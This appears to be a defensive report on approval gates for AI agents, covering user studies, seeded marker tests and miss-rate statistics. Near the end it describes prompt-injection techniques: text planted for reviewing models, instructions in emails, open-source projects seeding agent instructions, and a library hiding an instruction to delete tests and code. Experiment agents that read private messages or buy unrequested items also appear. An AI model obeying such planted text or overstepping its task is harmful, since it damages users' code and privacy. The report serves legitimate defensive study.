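Besides Hossain and colleagues' test of four approval views, one experiment from 2026 recorded what people decided. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, such as answering emails and booking a ride to the airport. Eleven served the user's stated goals and seven went beyond them, for example by reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Every request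 described the action accurately in plain words.

| Approval design | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Approved when asked about one |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person decides on every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| A model passes routine actions and refers the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| The person sets four standing rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

People who decided on every action also refused about 6% of the actions the task needed (their false alarm rate). They spent about eight seconds on each decision.

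The blocking rates depend both on whether people noticed that an action was unrequested and on whether they objected to it. When asked about every action, 30 of 34 people let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, but only 7 let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Some of them may have welcomed the call. Nobody would welcome a payload, so people who recognise one should block it more often than they blocked these actions. However, this agent hid nothing and more than a third of its actions were unrequested, so those actions were probably easier to notice than a hidden payload would be.

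The standing rules did worst, although they were meant to give people more control. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. People who had chosen "never" for a kind of action saw no requests for it, so those who did see requests may have been more permissive. That can't explain the low blocking rate of 39.6%, which includes everything the rules blocked automatically. The comparison is weaker because Yan later recruited extra people for the rules group alone, so not everyone was assigned to a group at random.

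The middle row also shows what happened when unrequested actions were less rare. The model referred ten actions to each person, including all seven unrequested ones, so 70% of the requests deserved a refusal. People still blocked no more than when they decided on all 18 actions. Filtering out harmless requests saves time, but it may not improve decisions that depend more on judgement than on spotting a problem.

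### Habits of developers who use agents

The other 2026 studies describe habits, products or past accidents, and none gives a catch rate. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% said they often approve at least one type of action, such as running a command or using the internet, without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

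Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who inspect the difference view reported fewer careless approvals of destructive commands and of access to sensitive data. Having something concrete to look at may help, or careful developers may be more likely both to inspect the view and to review actions closely.

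For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. How closely the practitioners examined a request depended on their trust in the agent, the importance of the task, the possible consequences and the time they had. The researchers warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue. Marta's approval of a hundred replies to Northfield in a row is therefore a poor reason for the gate to send the next one without asking her.

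Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that 15 of 21 agent products ask the user to approve individual actions while the agent works. They write that a single request to reorganise some code can lead to dozens of prompts. They still consider this design highly secure because every sensitive action needs consent. The simulated-day experiment suggests that they are too generous, since participants approved four in ten of the actions they should have refused.

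*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 reports of agents misusing files. The way users reviewed requests contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had let the agent act without asking, and the others involved the uninformative prompts described earlier. The reports include only cases where something went wrong, so, like the public record of attacks, they can't give a failure rate for approval. Among the 105, the most common failure was having no review at all, so a company should check whether its employees can turn off the approval step.

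Observational data on code weakly support the same conclusion. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Code in the Wild*, used software to guess which changes in leading GitHub projects came from AI. They report that flaws introduced by AI last longer where review is shallow. But neglected projects probably have both shallow reviews and slow repairs, so better review might not have gotten the flaws fixed much sooner.

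### Which remedies help

Asking people to look for security flaws had by far the largest effect in the code experiments, and it takes almost no effort. However, participants got the request only once, and it was always justified. If the same sentence appeared above each of 1,000 drafts a day, it would be unjustified for nearly all of them, and Marta would soon stop reading it. The gate could instead show a request only when its own checks find something, and include what they found. For example, "This change affects who can see supplier prices" gives Jonas a specific question to answer. Nobody seems to have tested whether such targeted requests keep their effect over months.

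Checklists did not measurably improve detection in the 2022 experiment. Both lists contained items that pointed to the planted flaws, but more than half of the people who used them still missed the logged passwords. Everyone with a checklist had also been asked to look for security flaws, so the lists might still help reviewers who haven't been asked. A company that wants a checklist should leave out every question that software can answer, such as whether a recipient is new, and keep the few that need a person's knowledge.

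The evidence for smaller drafts comes mostly from reviewers' self-reports. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 55% found large changes hard to review and 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with agents. But in the two experiments by Braz, many reviewers missed the flaws even though the changes were only 137 to 160 lines long. Smaller drafts also mean more approval requests, which brings back approval fatigue.

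*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* proposes a file system that holds the agent's changes in copies of the files until the user reviews them all together at the end. In 11 test tasks with hidden side effects, the agent noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the user would have had to find it in the final list of changes. I would divide drafts by kind more than by size, so that the reviewer sees a change to an access check separately, not among 40 harmless edits to page layout.

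A second reader helps. Panko's students found 63% of the errors working alone and 83% after meeting in groups of three. If three people each had an independent 63% chance of finding an error, the probability that at least one of them would find it is 1 − 0.37³, or 95%. The groups fell short of that because some errors were hard for everybody. The meetings only combined what the members had already found, so a company can skip the meeting and merge the readers' notes.

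Two readers with the same knowledge tend to miss the same things, so Marta gains more from a review by the colleague who manages the shared files than from one by another buyer. It also helps not to tell the second reader that someone has already approved the draft, because each may otherwise rely on the other. A second reader isn't worth the effort for most drafts, but makes sense for payments, access rights and anything sent to many outsiders.

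### A model as the second reader

A model can read every draft, and reviewing each one in a separate session keeps a long run of harmless drafts from influencing it. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) tested how well models find flaws in their own code. Five models wrote code for 50 tasks, and a mathematical solver proved that some of it was unsafe by finding inputs that would trigger the faults. Each model then reviewed the security of its own unsafe code. Together, the models found 70 of the 89 flaws (79%). GPT-4o found 12 of its 18, and Mistral Large found all 17 of its own.

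Asking the models to write secure code from the start helped much less, reducing the share of unsafe programs from 64.8% to 60.8%. So a separate review is worthwhile, even if the model that wrote the draft does it. A review may also find flaws that fixed tools miss, since the analysis tool CodeQL found none of 90 proven flaws in the same collection.

The 79% doesn't show how many flaws an approval gate would catch. All 89 pieces of code were unsafe, so a model that condemned everything would have scored 100%, and Mistral Large's perfect result doesn't show that it can tell safe code from unsafe code. Blain and Noiseux also run a company whose own tool identified the flaws, and the models they tested are now old. Most importantly, the flaws were unintentional, mostly numbers that grow too large for the memory set aside for them. An attacker can also plant text aimed at the reviewing model,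 like the comment in NVIDIA's test.

The reviewing model should therefore start without the agent's conversation and read the user's request together with the trusted card. It should be able to hold a draft but not release one that another check has held. If an attacker fools the model, Marta still gets the same draft and warnings as before. A green tick from the model may make her read them less carefully, so the view should show the model's objections but not its approval.

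## Testing a commit gate and estimating what it misses

The experiments on planted flaws involved other people and other material, so Marta's company can't assume its own gate has the same catch rates. It can measure its gate with seeded tests, in which a tester mixes harmless flawed drafts into the real work going through the gate that day.

### Setting up the test

The tester needs a separate set of test flaws, or *markers*, for each carrier, because a gate that stops every strange link may still miss every strange formula. A marker has to resemble a payload but be harmless. For instance, a test recipient can be a company-owned mailbox under an unfamiliar domain, and a test link can lead to an empty page on the company's server.

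Marta will approve some of the drafts that contain markers, so the gate has to block them after her decision. The tester gives the digest of each test draft to the code that releases drafts, and that code blocks any draft with a matching digest. Marta then learns what she missed, and the unaltered reply returns to her queue. If the block fails, Northfield gets an email with an odd but harmless address in the CC line.

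Only the tester should know the markers. Developers who know them can write rules that catch only those markers, and approvers who know them will look for them. Staff should know that tests take place, but they should treat a suspected test like any other suspicious draft. Otherwise an attacker could benefit from making a payload look like a test.

Marta may also reject a test draft for an unrelated reason, such as a clumsy sentence. The gate should prompt her for a reason, and the tester should count a catch only if she mentions the marker.

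The company can test the automatic checks without interrupting anyone by running thousands of test drafts through a copy of the gate overnight. Only tests of the people who approve drafts need real working conditions. The tester could also test the agent and the gate together by planting an instruction in an incoming email that tells the agent to put a marker in its draft. But if agents follow 3% of such instructions, it would take 2,000 emails to get 60 markers to the gate.

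*A daily scan for poisoned agent-config files* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes a small test of an automatic check at the firm Workloft. Bob is the firm's coding agent. The check scans new or changed agent instruction files for warning signs, such as long encoded passages or commands that download a program and immediately run it. It caught all 10 files the firm had planted and flagged 3 of 116 real ones (2.6%), all three of them the firm's own security scripts. The firm wrote both the check and the planted files, and it modelled the files on three known attack campaigns, so the result is weak evidence of how well the check would catch a new kind of attack.

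### Test images in airport baggage screening

Airports have run seeded tests for more than two decades. In *threat image projection*, software adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. After the screener decides whether the bag is safe, the machine reveals that the threat was a test. Missing it does no harm, because the weapon or bomb was never in the bag.

In 2005, Franziska Hofer and Adrian Schwaninger studied whether airports could use the results to judge individual screeners. They recommended pooling data over time, because each screener sees too few test images in a short period. They also called for a large set of images that represents the real threats, since a screener's score depends on the object, the angle and how full the bag is. For the same reasons, Marta's company can't fairly compare her with a colleague after a month of tests.

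A good score on test images also doesn't measure how well a checkpoint stops attacks that avoid the X-ray machine. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security had got mock explosives or banned weapons through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. American airports had been using test images for years by then. The undercover tests covered the whole checkpoint, including the body scanners, so the two measures don't contradict each other. As well as counting markers, a company should let a skilled colleague try to get a harmless payload out by any route.

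Seeded tests also make flaws more common. Suppose the company tests ten carriers with 60 markers each over six months, among 180,000 drafts. Approvers would encounter a flaw in one draft in 300 instead of one in 30,000. This probably keeps them more alert, as the luggage experiments suggest. But the measured catch rate then holds only as long as the tests continue.

### What a perfect score proves

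If the gate stops all 20 test drafts, its true miss rate may still be well above zero. A gate with miss rate *p* stops 20 independent test drafts in a row with probability (1 − *p*)²⁰. The usual 95% bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139

A gate that misses more than 13.9% of payloads would therefore have less than a 5% chance of a perfect score. The same method gives these bounds for other results:

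| Tests | Misses | True miss rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 0 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 60 | 1 | 7.7% |
| 299 | 0 | 1.0% |

For tests without a miss, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives nearly the same answer. Workloft's 10 catches are compatible with a check that misses a quarter of such files. The firm had set a ceiling of 5% for false alarms, but 3 in 116 files are compatible with a true rate of up to about 6.5%.

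The bounds assume that the tests are independent and resemble the attacks the gate will face. Sixty copies of the same marker are closer to one test than to 60. The formula can be very misleading when these assumptions fail. For the 6,000 failed attempts on an email assistant, mentioned early in this report, it gives a bound of 0.05%. But Willison reports that the attempts, part of a challenge by Fernando Irarrázaval, had one goal, to make the assistant leak its secrets, and that the assistant ran on a single model, Opus 4.6, with rules against that attack. About 2,000 people took part, so many of the attempts were probably variations on earlier ones. The result is weak evidence about whether the same assistant would put a false delivery address in a draft.

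### Twenty attempts against a gate that misses one in ten

If a gate misses 10% of payloads, the probability that at least one of 20 independent attempts gets through is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Even with a miss rate of 4.9%, which 60 tests can't rule out even if the gate catches every payload, the probability is 63%.

The attacker's chance of success depends heavily on what the company does after a catch. If it stops all work on the sender's emails as soon as the gate catches one payload, the attacker succeeds only if the gate misses his first attempt, which has a probability of 10%. He can come back under another name, but each new name takes some effort. Anyone who rejects a suspicious draft should therefore report it instead of just asking the agent for a new one.

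### Two hundred alerts for ten bad drafts

Suppose that 10 of 10,000 drafts are harmful, and that an automatic check has a catch rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 2%. It produces:

- 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 real alerts
- 0.02 × 9,990 = 199.8 false alarms

That makes about 209 alerts, of which one in 22 is real. At two minutes each, reviewing them takes one person seven hours. Raising the catch rate to 100% would add only half a real alert, so the proportion would hardly change. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.2% would leave about 30 alerts, one in three of them real.

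At Marta's company, where perhaps one draft in 30,000 is harmful, the same check, with its 2% false alarm rate, would raise about 600 false alarms for each real alert. The company should therefore not show Marta these alerts unless the gate can filter them first, for example by dropping alerts about new recipients whose addresses she typed herself. The company can measure the false alarm rate on its ordinary drafts without planting anything, but somebody has to examine a sample of the alerts to confirm they are false.

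### Two checks in a row

A company can multiply the miss rates of two checks only if their errors are independent. If software misses 20% of payloads and Marta, checking second, misses 30%, together they miss 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% only if she is no more likely to miss a payload that the software missed than one it caught.

In practice, the software and Marta often miss the same payloads, because one that looks ordinary is hard for both to catch. Suppose the software misses 20 of 100 payloads. If Marta would miss 15 of those 20 and 15 of the other 80, her overall miss rate is still 30%, but 15% of the payloads get past both checks. In the worst case, she misses all 20 and so catches nothing the software missed.

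The company therefore needs Marta's miss rate for payloads that the software lets through, not her overall miss rate. To measure it, the tester should first run all markers through the automatic checks and then give her the ones that passed. The combined false alarm rate, however, is nearly the sum of the two separate rates. If the software wrongly stops 2% of harmless drafts and Marta wrongly stops 3%, together they stop almost 5%.

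### Attackers who choose and adapt

A gate's past catch rate is best treated as an upper estimate of its catch rate against a determined attacker, partly because the attacker can choose the carrier. A gate that misses 2% of payloads in each of five carriers and 40% in spreadsheets has an average miss rate of 8.3% across the six. An attacker who discovers this weakness will send only spreadsheets, and the gate will miss 40% of his payloads.

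The attacker also learns from his attempts. If a payload sends data to his server, he knows at once that it worked and can reuse that version. He may also have a copy of the same mail program or agent toolkit and practise on it without setting off alerts at Marta's company. Even the agents trained with PIPETTE resisted ready-made attacks far better than rewritten ones.

The markers come from attacks the tester knows, but the attacker is looking for one the tester hasn't thought of. The company should add markers whenever someone publishes a new technique, and repeat the tests after every change of model, mail program or gate.

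### Markers in open-source projects

In June 2026 Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, described placing prompt injections in his own projects to expose contributions that an AI system wrote and nobody reviewed. The contributor is the approver here, because she commits her agent's work by proposing it to the project. If the proposal shows signs of the planted instruction, she probably didn't read it closely.

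Ghostty's *AI Usage Policy* requires contributors to disclose any AI use and to understand all the code they submit. According to SpecStory's *Mitchell Hashimoto on the AI-Assisted Future of Open Source*, about half of the proposed changes included a disclosure within weeks of the rule taking effect. But a disclosure depends on the contributor's honesty and doesn't show whether she read the code.

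Churchill (2026), in *Open source set a trap in the file the agent obeys*, reports that two large Linux projects now use similar markers. NetworkManager's instruction file tells agents to put the word "biblioklept", meaning a book thief, into any message they write to the project, and a program searches submissions for it. The instruction file in systemd, the software that starts and manages most Linux systems, makes the agent add a note at the top of the project's README. The contributor should delete the note to confirm that she has reviewed the change. Whittaker (2026), in *systemd 262 Released with Static PID 1, Intel TDX, TPM Improvements*, confirms that the version released on 22 September includes such a marker.

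The systemd note is a better test of review than NetworkManager's word, which shows only that an agent wrote the message. A careful contributor may leave that word in because the project asked for it. Neither marker gives a catch rate, because maintainers can't tell why a submission lacks one. A person may have written the submission by hand, a contributor may have read and removed the marker, or an agent may have ignored the instruction or removed the marker itself. As agents get better at resisting injections, fewer submissions will carry a marker.

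Churchill objects that the method relies on the same weakness attackers use, since whoever writes the file steers the agent. He still asks contributors to leave the markers in place. A more serious objection is that a badly chosen instruction can do harm. Jacobs, in *A Java library just tried to trick AI coding agents*, describes how Johannes Link, the developer of the testing library jqwik, added an instruction to its output for agents to delete tests and code, and hid the line from people watching the screen. Ramon Batllet, who discovered it, did not object to resisting AI use, but to harming the person whose agent obeyed. Claude noticed the instruction and ignored it, but Batllet warned that a less robust agent might not. Link later documented what the library does.

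A harmless marker can still hurt the contributor it exposes. Under Ghostty's policy, people who submit bad AI work risk being put on a public list that other projects may use, so a mistaken judgement could harm a contributor's reputation beyond Ghostty. SpecStory reports that Hashimoto himself regretted losing a contributor who left after harsh feedback. A maintainer who finds a marker would do better to ask the contributor to explain the change before doing anything else.

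Marta's company can avoid these problems by planting its markers directly in drafts, where it knows how many there are and can stop every one.

### Where to test software and where to test people

The table shows which kind of check is possible for each carrier, and so where a company should focus its tests. Testing human reviewers is worthwhile only where reading the draft can reveal something, and those tests should use the same approval view as real drafts.

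| Carrier | Is an automatic check possible? | Is human reading useful? | Neither is sufficient against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible and reordering characters | Yes, by scanning the stored text | Only if the view writes them out | A single character that is legitimate in one language and misleading in another |
| Look-alike names | Yes, against a list of protected names | Slightly | A name that is on nobody's list |
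| Links and remote images | Yes, with exact addresses and no remote images | For false login pages, but not for leaked data | Information conveyed by the choice among permitted links |
| Recipients | Yes, against contacts and past mail | Yes, since the approver knows who belongs | A familiar mailbox that an attacker controls |
| Sharing and other settings | Yes, against the request and fixed defaults | Yes, if the view states the consequence | Access that someone widens after the release |
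| Spreadsheet formulas | Yes, by comparing patterns and recalculating | Yes, for the exceptions | A false figure in a correct formula, if no record contradicts it |
| Generated files | Yes, by rebuilding them | Hardly | A payload in the source, or a compromised build tool |
| Access checks in code | Partly, by trying every kind of account | Yes, if the reviewer knows the rule | A rule that nobody wrote down or remembers |
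| Packages | Yes, by age, publisher and history | Rarely, because there is too much code | A trusted package that turns hostile |
| Statements in the text | Only if the company has a record to compare | Yes, if the approver asks the source | A plausible falsehood that nobody has reason to check |
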